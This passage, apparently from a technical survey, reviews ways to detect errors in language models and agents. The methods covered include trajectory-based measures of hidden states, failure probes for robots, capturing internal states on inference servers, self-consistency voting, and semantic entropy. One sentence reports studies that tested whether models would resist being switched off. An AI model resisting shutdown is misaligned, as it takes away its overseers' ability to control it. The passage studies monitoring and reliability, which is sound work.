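Other researchers treat the hidden states as a series of points along a path, or trajectory, that the model follows as it runs. They borrow tools from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes.

The standard measure of this sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If their distance is d(0) at the start and d(t) after t steps, the exponent λ satisfies

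d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

Suppose two trajectories start 0.001 apart and are 0.008 apart after three steps. The distance has doubled at each step, so the exponent λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The trajectories separate when λ is positive and converge when it is negative.

Jaca and colleagues tried to estimate the exponent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, by running it on a prompt and on slightly altered versions at temperature zero. The exponential curve usually fitted poorly. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink, which gives a negative exponent. The distance then jumped when the runs chose different tokens. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which part of the run the researcher uses.

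For this reason, they also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens two runs produce before their outputs differ. A short time means the model is sensitive to small changes. Someone who has only the text can measure this time too.

However, divergence is a poor sign of error. In Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman experiment, the responses first split between two correct descriptions of the same birthplace. Jaca and colleagues were testing whether language models behave chaotically, so they did not compare either measure with the correctness of the model's answers.

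One experiment gives good evidence that attention carries a small change in the prompt forward until it alters the text. Researchers limited the model's attention to a fixed number of recent tokens and varied that number. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window while the new text was still identical. With large windows, they diverged, but later.

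### A substitute based on step size

Measuring separation takes at least two runs, which is awkward for a live monitor. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, used a substitute that needs only one. If z(t) is the hidden state at step t, they calculate

log(‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖)

where the double bars stand for length. This is the logarithm of the latest step's length divided by the length of the step before. They call the trajectory locally diverging if the result is positive and converging if it is negative.

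If a trajectory moves along a line from 0 to 2 and then to 5, its steps have lengths 2 and 3, so the substitute measure is ln(3/2), or about 0.41, which counts as diverging. A second trajectory that moves from 0.01 to 2.01 and then to 5.01 stays exactly 0.01 away from the first, so the Lyapunov exponent over these steps is zero. Two trajectories can also start close together and separate by taking steps of constant length in different directions, in which case the substitute measure is zero for both. It measures only whether steps are getting longer within one trajectory, regardless of what nearby trajectories do.

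The substitute makes some sense if the same rule produces every step. Applying the rule to z(t−1) and z(t) then gives z(t) and z(t+1), so the ratio shows how much the rule spreads z(t−1) and z(t) apart. This would approximate the Lyapunov exponent if the points were very close, but in the example they are 2 units apart. A language model also uses earlier states at each step, so the rule changes during the run.

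Duraipandian and colleagues applied the measure to CODI and COCONUT, two systems built on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Both use latent reasoning: they work through a problem in a series of hidden states, six in this case, instead of writing out the steps in words. On 8,792 school mathematics problems, the measure stayed negative for CODI but rose sharply in the middle of the series for COCONUT. The researchers interpret the rise as the model exploring several lines of reasoning, but they accept that confirming this would need further experiments.

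They also tested separation properly by adding random noise to the input, running the models again and measuring how far the new trajectory moved from the original. With small and moderate noise, trajectories that led to wrong answers moved further on average than those that led to right ones. This makes sensitivity to noise a plausible warning sign. However, the study presents the comparison as average curves, without an AUROC or a threshold, so it does not show how many errors a monitor would catch.

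Other comparisons with correctness were less encouraging. In two kinds of plot, the average paths for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. The study also reports total path length inconsistently. Correct answers have shorter paths in CODI according to its discussion, but slightly longer paths in both systems according to its detailed results.

### A composite index from neuroscience

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, adapted measures that neuroscientists use to tell waking brains from anaesthetised ones. They recorded 128 numbers from the hidden states of GPT-2 medium at each of 256 tokens, which gave them 128 series comparable to the signals from electrodes on a scalp.

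The first component of their index is the Hurst exponent, H, which describes whether a series tends to keep moving in the same direction. To estimate it, they subtract each series' average, compute a running total of the results and split that total into windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. They fit a straight line in each window and measure how far the total deviates from it. H measures how fast these deviations grow with window length. If doubling the window length multiplies the deviations by about 1.41, H is 0.5 and the series has no memory. If it doubles them, H is 1 and trends persist strongly.

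In waking brains, H is typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so Ugail and Howard reward values near 0.7:

adjusted H = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²))

This equals 1 when H is 0.7 and falls to 0.61 when H is 0.55 or 0.85. They acknowledge that there is no established reason why 0.7 should be the best value for a language model.

The other component of the index is metastability, which measures how much the series drift in and out of step with one another. The researchers filter each series to keep only its slow waves and find each wave's position in its cycle at every token. From these positions they calculate a synchrony score, which is 1 if all the waves are at the same point in their cycles and 0 if they are evenly spread. Metastability is the standard deviation of this score over the run. To get the final index, the researchers standardise the adjusted H and the metastability over all runs in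 the experiment and average the two.

The experiment compared five conditions, with 15 runs of each. The index averaged 0.41 when the researchers gave the model prompts that required reasoning and −0.58 when they asked it to repeat a word or phrase. It averaged −0.19 when they made the text erratic by raising the temperature to 2.5. It averaged 0.17 when they removed some attention heads and 0.19 when they added noise to some weights.

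After correction for multiple tests, the reasoning condition differed significantly only from the high-temperature condition. The difference between reasoning and repetition was larger but not significant, with a reported t statistic of 2.48. The published averages and standard errors imply a value of about 7.9, so the figures are inconsistent. Temperature is also a simpler explanation than reasoning for the one significant result, because the high-temperature text was far more random.

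Ugail and Howard did not compare the index with answer quality, and they state that its relevance to task performance is unknown. The index would also be hard to use as a monitor because a run's score depends on the other runs in the experiment. A new request has no score until someone chooses a set of runs to compare it with.

### Trajectories over a conversation

*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for dynamical measures because it compares them with success throughout. The study recorded one hidden state per turn in multi-turn agents, at the end of each user message. It used Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and programming tasks revealed bit by bit, and on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench.

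The measure of direction, called temporal curvature, is the cosine of the angle between two successive movements of the hidden state. It is 1 if the state keeps going the same way, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses. The measure of spread, called the variance slope, shows whether the states scatter more or less widely as the conversation continues.

Failed conversations had lower curvature on average in all six combinations of task and model tested, meaning the hidden state reversed direction more sharply. The gap ranged from 0.03 on retail tasks to 0.15 on programming. Failed conversations also had a lower variance slope in all six, as if the model had settled too early on a narrow range of possibilities. The difference in variance slope was statistically significant except in the two airline comparisons. If the airline tasks came from the original τ-bench, faulty answer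 keys could have blurred the difference, because some successes would count as failures.

Failed conversations tend to be longer, which could have produced false differences here too, so Liang and colleagues compared conversations at matching turns. They also had the system switch on extra reasoning for a turn when the trajectory suggested that failure was near. The success rate on τ-bench rose from 24.1% to 39.6%, and the agent used 11.2% fewer tokens. A gain of this size matters more to an operator than a difference between averages, although the agents still failed most of their tasks.

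### Robots that may be about to fail

Robots are a good test of internal monitoring because a failed grasp can break a dish within seconds, and success is usually easy to judge afterwards. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Accurate labels for training a probe are still hard to get. It is easy to record that a run failed, but expensive to have experts mark when it went wrong. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, most of its steps were fine. A probe trained to treat every step of that run as a failure would learn from many wrong labels.

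In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a failure detector with only one label per run, indicating whether the run failed. The detector is a small network that takes the model's hidden states up to each step and gives that step a failure score from 0 to 1. One part of the training target requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. This does not specify where the failure happened, so the network has to find the most revealing step. Another part treats the point where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and requires the average score to be higher after that point than before it.

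The researchers use conformal prediction to choose the alarm threshold. They collect scores from successful runs that they did not use in training and set a limit for each moment in the run. If new successful runs are like the old ones, the share that trigger a false alarm stays below a level the user chooses. The main results are averages over levels of 15%, 20% and 25%, and false alarms at those rates would interrupt a working robot often.

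The table compares the method with SAFE-MLP, an earlier detector that applies the run's label to all its steps. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. A detector that guesses at random would score 50%. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are the robot models.

| Robot model and test | Hide-and-Seek: seen tasks | Hide-and-Seek: new tasks | SAFE-MLP: seen tasks | SAFE-MLP: new tasks |
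|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 simulation | 85.2% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 simulation | 88.5% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulation | 85.6% | 71.3% | 78.8% | 64.1% |
| π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | 96.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% | 79.7% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 96.8% | 97.2% | 78.4% | 87.8% |

SAFE-MLP did better on the cube tasks it was trained on, but its score fell by almost 20 points on new ones. The results on new tasks matter more because a household robot will constantly encounter arrangements of objects that its makers never tested. Park and colleagues also tried EigenScore, the measure from INSIDE, with ten sampled actions per step, but it reached only 67% on new tasks with OpenVLA.

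The detector takes about a thousandth of a second per step. A separate vision-language model that watched the camera images took 2.3 seconds per step and was less accurate, at 71% compared with the detector's 84%. The comparison used only one mid-sized vision-language model. A stronger one might be more accurate, but it would probably be slower. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) also found in simulation that monitors using a robot model's internal activations performed best overall.

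### Getting hidden states out of a working server

Most research on hidden states is done on machines that run one experiment at a time. Commercial servers process many requests together and keep few intermediate results. Storing them all would take a lot of space. Llama-3.1-8B produces a hidden state of 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers, which comes to about 260 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt.

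A simple linear probe avoids most of this overhead because it can run on the GPU beside the model and return a single number per token. Exporting the full states is harder because the usual tools pause the model while they copy data to the computer's main memory. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) took seven sets of values from every layer. Doing this with standard PyTorch hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer finishes, added 34% to 60% to processing time.

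DMI-Lib quickly copies the model's internal states to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate process then moves them to main memory while the model keeps running. In its developers' tests, this added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead. On a live server with a moderate load, the average was about 6%. With vLLM Hook, an add-on for vLLM, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first word, even at one request per second.

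The connection between the GPU and main memory still limits how quickly internal data can be recorded. Yu and colleagues recorded 325 kinds of internal data while the model processed prompts, which is when it produces such data fastest. Processing took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. An operator facing this delay has to accept it, record less or let the system skip recording for some requests. Skipping would undermine the argument that internal monitoring covers every request.

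A monitor meant to stop errors also has to match each hidden state to the right customer's request. The server combines tokens from many requests in one large table and rearranges them at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that redoes the matching each time. The library can run a probe inline, where it holds up the model until it has a result and can cancel the request, or asynchronously in the background, where it causes no delay but can only observe.

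With vLLM, an inline probe that makes the model wait delays every request in the batch. A cancelled request produces at least one more token before it stops. The extra token should rarely matter for a refund agent, because the agent has to finish writing a command before the booking system can carry it out. The operator must also decide what happens when a probe takes too long. The library can let the request continue, which risks missing an error, or cancel it, which may turn away a customer whose request was fine.

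Mistakes in this software can be hard to notice. For models in the Llama family, vLLM delays one of the additions that produce the hidden state. Khatri warns that a simple hook would therefore capture the wrong numbers. The probe would still return a score, but it would be meaningless. The library corrects for this and checks that its developers have tested it with the version of vLLM in use.

Recording a model's internal states can change its output. Yu and colleagues found that most of their recording points left the output identical to the last bit. But with 16-bit numbers, recording the queries and keys used in attention prevented the software from combining some calculations and changed the rounding. Switching on a monitor could therefore occasionally change the answer being checked, as changing the batch size can.

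## Does agreement between a model's answers show that they are right?

An operator who can't see a model's hidden states can still ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. This requires no answer key, so it can be done even on live requests. But agreement doesn't reliably show that the answers are right, so consistency tests can't replace accuracy tests. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the agreement then makes the error look more trustworthy.

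### Why right answers should coincide

Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. People who add up a long column of figures correctly all reach the same total, while those who slip usually make different slips and reach different totals. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied this idea to language models. They asked a model to write out its reasoning before each answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and sampled 40 attempts at each question. They then ignored the reasoning and chose the final answer a that received the most votes:

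votes for a = Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the answer from attempt i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. They called the method self-consistency.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. One version of GPT-3 also gained 17.9 points, but the much weaker UL2-20B gained only 3.2. Giving more weight to attempts to which the model assigned higher probabilities did not help PaLM, which then scored 74.1%. The model gave similar probabilities to all its attempts, so the probabilities did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

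Voting picks the model's most common answer, which can be right even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% of its answers are spread evenly over seven wrong ones, each gets only 10%, and the right answer wins once there are enough votes. But if 40% of its answers are the same wrong one, that answer wins, and more votes only make this more certain.

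If there are only two options, such as approving or denying a refund, all wrong answers are the same. Suppose an airline's agent makes 11 independent decisions about a request and acts on the majority. The majority is right 75% of the time if each decision has a 60% chance of being right, but only 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

### Semantic entropy

To count votes, a program has to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but harder for sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. The researchers used another language model to judge this. They then calculated the entropy of the groups:

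SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c. The standard version estimates P(c) from the probabilities the model gave to its words. A simpler version, which needs only the text, uses the share of answers in each group.

One of the paper's examples is a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names KRAS G12D instead. Suppose ten answers, all worded differently, fall into three groups:

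| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. A program that compared only the wording would give 2.30 for these ten answers even if they all meant the same thing.

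Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school mathematics. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated without regard to meaning scored 0.69, and a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. Semantic entropy sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm.

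The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, where the model may give a different answer on the next attempt. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

### Agreement between an agent's runs

An operator can compare an agent's actions as well as its answers. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, for 1,140 runs in total. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Yagubyan used edit distance, as Rabanser and colleagues did, to score how similar the order of tools was from run to run. Yagubyan also scored the similarity of the arguments, which are the details an agent passes to a tool, such as a date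 or a search term.

When a model's choice of tools on a task was highly consistent (a score of at least 0.90), 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools was not significantly related to success, probably because much of it was harmless. For example, searches for "alice" and "Alice" find the same contact.

The grading explains part of the gap. A run counted as correct only if it used every tool the task required, so a run that skipped one would both fail and differ from the others. Vague instructions could also have widened the gap, because they made tool choice less consistent and may have made the tasks harder.

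Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. When a model used no more than two different sequences of actions in its ten runs on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions weakened this relationship. It remained significant for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was consistent and correct on so many questions that little variation was left to explain.

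Mehta predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, using the best measure of disagreement for each model. On a smaller set of 100 questions and three models, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement and 0.48 to 0.55 for the models' stated confidence, which is close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Mehta then compared two ways of using three runs. One takes a majority vote, and the other answers only if all three runs agree.

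| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of vote | Accuracy when all agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 65% |

Voting helped little. With ten votes, Llama gained 4.4 points, but no other model gained more than 2. Mehta attributes the small gains to early mistakes, such as a poor first search, that commit an agent to the wrong path, so its errors tend to repeat. The small number of votes also matters, since Wang and colleagues used 40.

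Refusing to answer when the answers disagreed worked better for three of the models, but it left about 40% to 45% of questions for someone else to answer. It barely helped Gemini, whose errors were best predicted by the number of different action sequences, which a check on final answers does not measure. An operator would therefore need some labelled examples to find out which kind of agreement predicts correct answers for a given model.

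Filtering by agreement can't remove errors that an agent repeats. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent followed only one or two paths across all its runs and its majority answer was wrong. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Strict grading inflated the numbers somewhat because it rejected correct answers written in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". Such answers made up about 30% of the apparent consistent errors among the hardest questions.

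Mehta also ran the four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source software. The models came in the same order as on HotpotQA when ranked by how much their number of steps varied. This suggests that consistency is partly a trait of the model. Mehta had success rates for only ten of these tasks, so the results do not show that consistent programming runs are more often correct.

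Inconsistency also affects rankings of models. Mehta drew one HotpotQA run per question for each model, ranked the models by accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the repetitions, the order differed from the one based on all runs. Llama and Gemini were only 1.5 points apart, and Claude and GPT-5 1.9, so small changes could easily swap the models in either pair. A single benchmark run is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between models with similar accuracy.

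### How often confident agreement is wrong

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. As models grew larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more so. A larger model therefore makes fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them can't be detected by checking whether its answers agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarizes results in which semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but self-consistent ones with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

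*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest audit of agreement. As part of a graduate course, 53 students collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 answers per question in each test. The questions came from GPQA, a set of four-option questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

Agreement was always positively correlated with correctness, but only weakly. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The table shows some of the GPQA results. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the answers to a question matched.

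| Model | Average agreement | Majority correct | Questions with high agreement | Wrong despite high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The full-size GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement between its answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. Even when agreement was high, almost half of its answers were wrong.

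The correlations were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), as we would expect if wrong answers scatter. Two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time on GPQA but only about once in 1,000 times on AIME.

The students did not record the exact versions of the models. When Ding repeated part of the test with known versions, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the mini version, though both were 48% accurate. But GPT-4.1 is an old model without built-in reasoning, so its error rates should not be applied to newer models. In a smaller test of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where its answers showed high agreement. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 20%. Opus, the larger model, was again more consistent, but it was slightly less accurate.

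*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports a lower error rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Despite the paper's title, the models answered the questions and did not act as judges. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the text or translating it, and made three variants of each change. The test therefore covered robustness as well as consistency.

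About 90% of all results had a consistency score of at least 0.8, as did 60% of the wrong answers. In 77.7% of these high-scoring errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The counts in the study imply that 5.8% of the high-scoring results were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Keeping only the high-scoring results would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check first, but a bank that needed an error rate below 1% could not rely on it.

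### Why wrong answers coincide

Some agreement between a model's answers on multiple-choice tests comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Its majority answer had the same content in every order in only 35% of cases. Both GPT-4.1 and the mini version tended to avoid option D regardless of its content. A model with such a bias can pick the same letter repeatedly without having a stable answer to the question.

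Lucky guesses also weaken the link between agreement and correctness. Althoubi calculates that a model with accuracy a, whose guesses are right with probability c, answers a share (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions without guessing. The small model Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA questions right, which implies that it answered 18% without guessing. More than half of its correct answers would then be guesses, which no signal from the model could distinguish from wrong guesses. This limits the AUROC of any such signal to 0.735, so the 0.605 that agreement achieved is less poor than it would be if 1 were possible.

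Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers agree with each other more often. Comparisons between reasoning models and others usually can't prove that reasoning is the cause, because the models also differ in size and training. Althoubi therefore compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. The full study collected 74,944 answers from eight open-weight configurations, with eight answers per problem, on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and three sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME and AMC).

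For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If a model answers "12" three times and "15" twice, and both are wrong, four of the ten possible pairs match and C is 0.4.

Switching on reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, one for each model size on each benchmark. For the larger Qwen3 model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

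This did not make voting less effective overall, because reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting led to about a quarter fewer errors than using a single answer, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Agreement also remained a good warning signal there, with an AUROC of 0.92 and 0.94 for the two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning, and 0.95 and 0.96 without. Ding's pessimistic results therefore do not apply to every kind of question.

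Althoubi also tried to improve on voting by giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident. This weighting did not significantly outperform a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

Agreement on a wrong answer may reflect only a model's stable tendency to give it. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of giving the same wrong answer each time it answers a question. Fifty answers would then show strong agreement, but the fiftieth would add almost no evidence about whether the answer was right. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how far such tendencies explain real agreement. For questions that a model had answered in several sets of samples, they used all but one set to estimate how often it gave each answer. They then simulated independent answers with the same frequencies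 and compared the results with the set they had left out. They compared only sets in which the majority answer was wrong.

In the simulations for Ding's GPT-4.1 data, agreement was 81% to 93% as high as in the real answers on GPQA and 59% to 78% as high on AIME. For five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, simulated and real agreement were about equal on both benchmarks. The gap for GPT-4.1 may come from how Ding's students collected the data. They wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferred answer may have varied between students, and allowing for such variation was enough to explain the gap. The data for the open-weight models all came from one fixed procedure, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

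A few samples are enough to reveal a stable preference. In Ding's simulation, a system that stopped sampling once a consensus appeared used 60% fewer samples than one that always took 50, with the same error rate.

### Asking a second model

*Too Consistent to Detect* found that the errors one model repeats often differ from those another model repeats, so checking a second model's answer can expose some of them. But models share more errors than they would by chance. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from how often each model chose each option. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, while Zhang, Gondara and Novikova expected about 45 if the models had failed independently.

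Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key. On one GPQA question, all four models in Ding's comparison chose D, but the key listed B. It makes sense to check the key when several models give the same answer and the key lists a different one.

### How much error comes from inconsistency

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part. They use a standard formula from statistics:

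error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors come entirely from variance.

For programming tasks, the researchers score each test of the code as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a test passes in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The refund agent succeeds in 60% of runs, so its error is 0.4, with 0.16 from bias and 0.24 from variance. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 60% of its error. For a whole benchmark, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the total error. An agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks would score 0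 on this ratio, although its accuracy is also 60%.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included GPQA, the general knowledge test MMLU, SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related behavior, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. The share of error that came from inconsistency varied with the model and the task, but it rose consistently as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

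Models often reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty could have produced this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. One likely reason is that small variations accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all questions. As model size increased, the share of error from inconsistency fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. This share can rise even as a model improves. For example, if a small model never solves a task and a larger one solves it half the time, variance rises from zero to a high level.

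These results do not necessarily conflict with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning. The studies also used different measures. If a model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half, its wrong answers always coincide, but under the pass-or-fail formula, half of its error comes from inconsistency.

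Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging ten removed about 90% of it, but bias did not change. Averaging repeated answers can therefore reduce inconsistent errors but not consistent ones.

### When consistent errors are easier to handle

People who put consistency first reply that consistent errors are easier to reproduce and avoid, as in the earlier comparison of two agents with 60% accuracy. Fixes are also easier to confirm. If the refund agent denies every claim for flights cancelled because of a strike, the airline can change its instructions and run the same case again. If the agent denied only one such claim in 20, a successful run after the change would be weak evidence that the change worked.

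Agreement between a model's answers does not reveal the errors it repeats, so someone has to check for them. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend comparing a small sample of consistent answers with known correct ones before relying on agreement in a new field. At the error rate in their study, a sample of 100 would contain about six errors, giving a 95% Wilson interval for the error rate of 2.8% to 12.5%. That is enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure it precisely.

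The errors also have to follow a pattern that the operator can recognise, such as appearing in claims about strikes. In the finance study, consistent errors made up 3.8% of results on the easier analyst exam and 7.5% on FinQA, and they appeared under every kind of change to the questions. A company could not have removed most of them by excluding a small category.

Consistent errors can do more harm than random ones before anyone notices them. An agent that wrongly denies 1% of claims at random spreads the harm across customers, many of whom could succeed by applying again. One that always denies claims from a particular group, such as passengers who booked through a travel agent, leaves that group with no way to get a refund from it. If the group makes up 1% of claims, both agents have the same accuracy.

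Inconsistent errors may be easier to handle if the system can try several times before anyone acts on the result, as a research assistant can but a refund agent can't. Consistency is therefore most valuable for agents that take irreversible actions on familiar, recurring tasks, as long as someone checks their results against correct answers.

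## Do internal signals reveal errors that outputs do not?

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question can't expose errors it makes every time, so operators have reason to look for evidence in its hidden states. But a probe's AUROC alone can't show that hidden states reveal more than the outputs do. Suppose a probe detects wrong refund decisions by an airline's AI agent with an AUROC of 0.85. If most of the wrong decisions come in unusually long answers, a program that counts words might do just as well.

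Internal signals and outputs inevitably share some information, because the final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next word. The hidden states depend only on the model's weights and the text so far, so anyone with both could recompute them, apart from rounding differences. The practical question is whether a probe finds errors that the usual ways of reading outputs miss.

### Conditional gain

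The conditional gain measures how much hidden states improve the best detector that does without them:

conditional gain = AUROC(outputs and hidden states) − AUROC(best output-side predictor)

Suppose the best output-side predictor scores 0.80, a probe scores 0.78, and a classifier that uses both scores 0.84. The probe is weaker on its own, but adding it raises the score by 0.04 because it doesn't make all the same mistakes as the output-side predictor. Out of every 100 random pairs of one error and one correct answer, the combined classifier ranks about four more correctly than the output-side predictor does alone.

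*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured this gain for two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two cybersecurity tasks. One task used multiple-choice questions. In the other, which was open-ended, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to recall its identifier in a public catalogue. An open-ended answer counted as an error only if it contained an identifier that did not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct.

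The researchers gathered five blocks of output-side information:

- the answer itself, meaning the identifier or the chosen letter
- its form, such as its length
- the text of the response or of the chosen option
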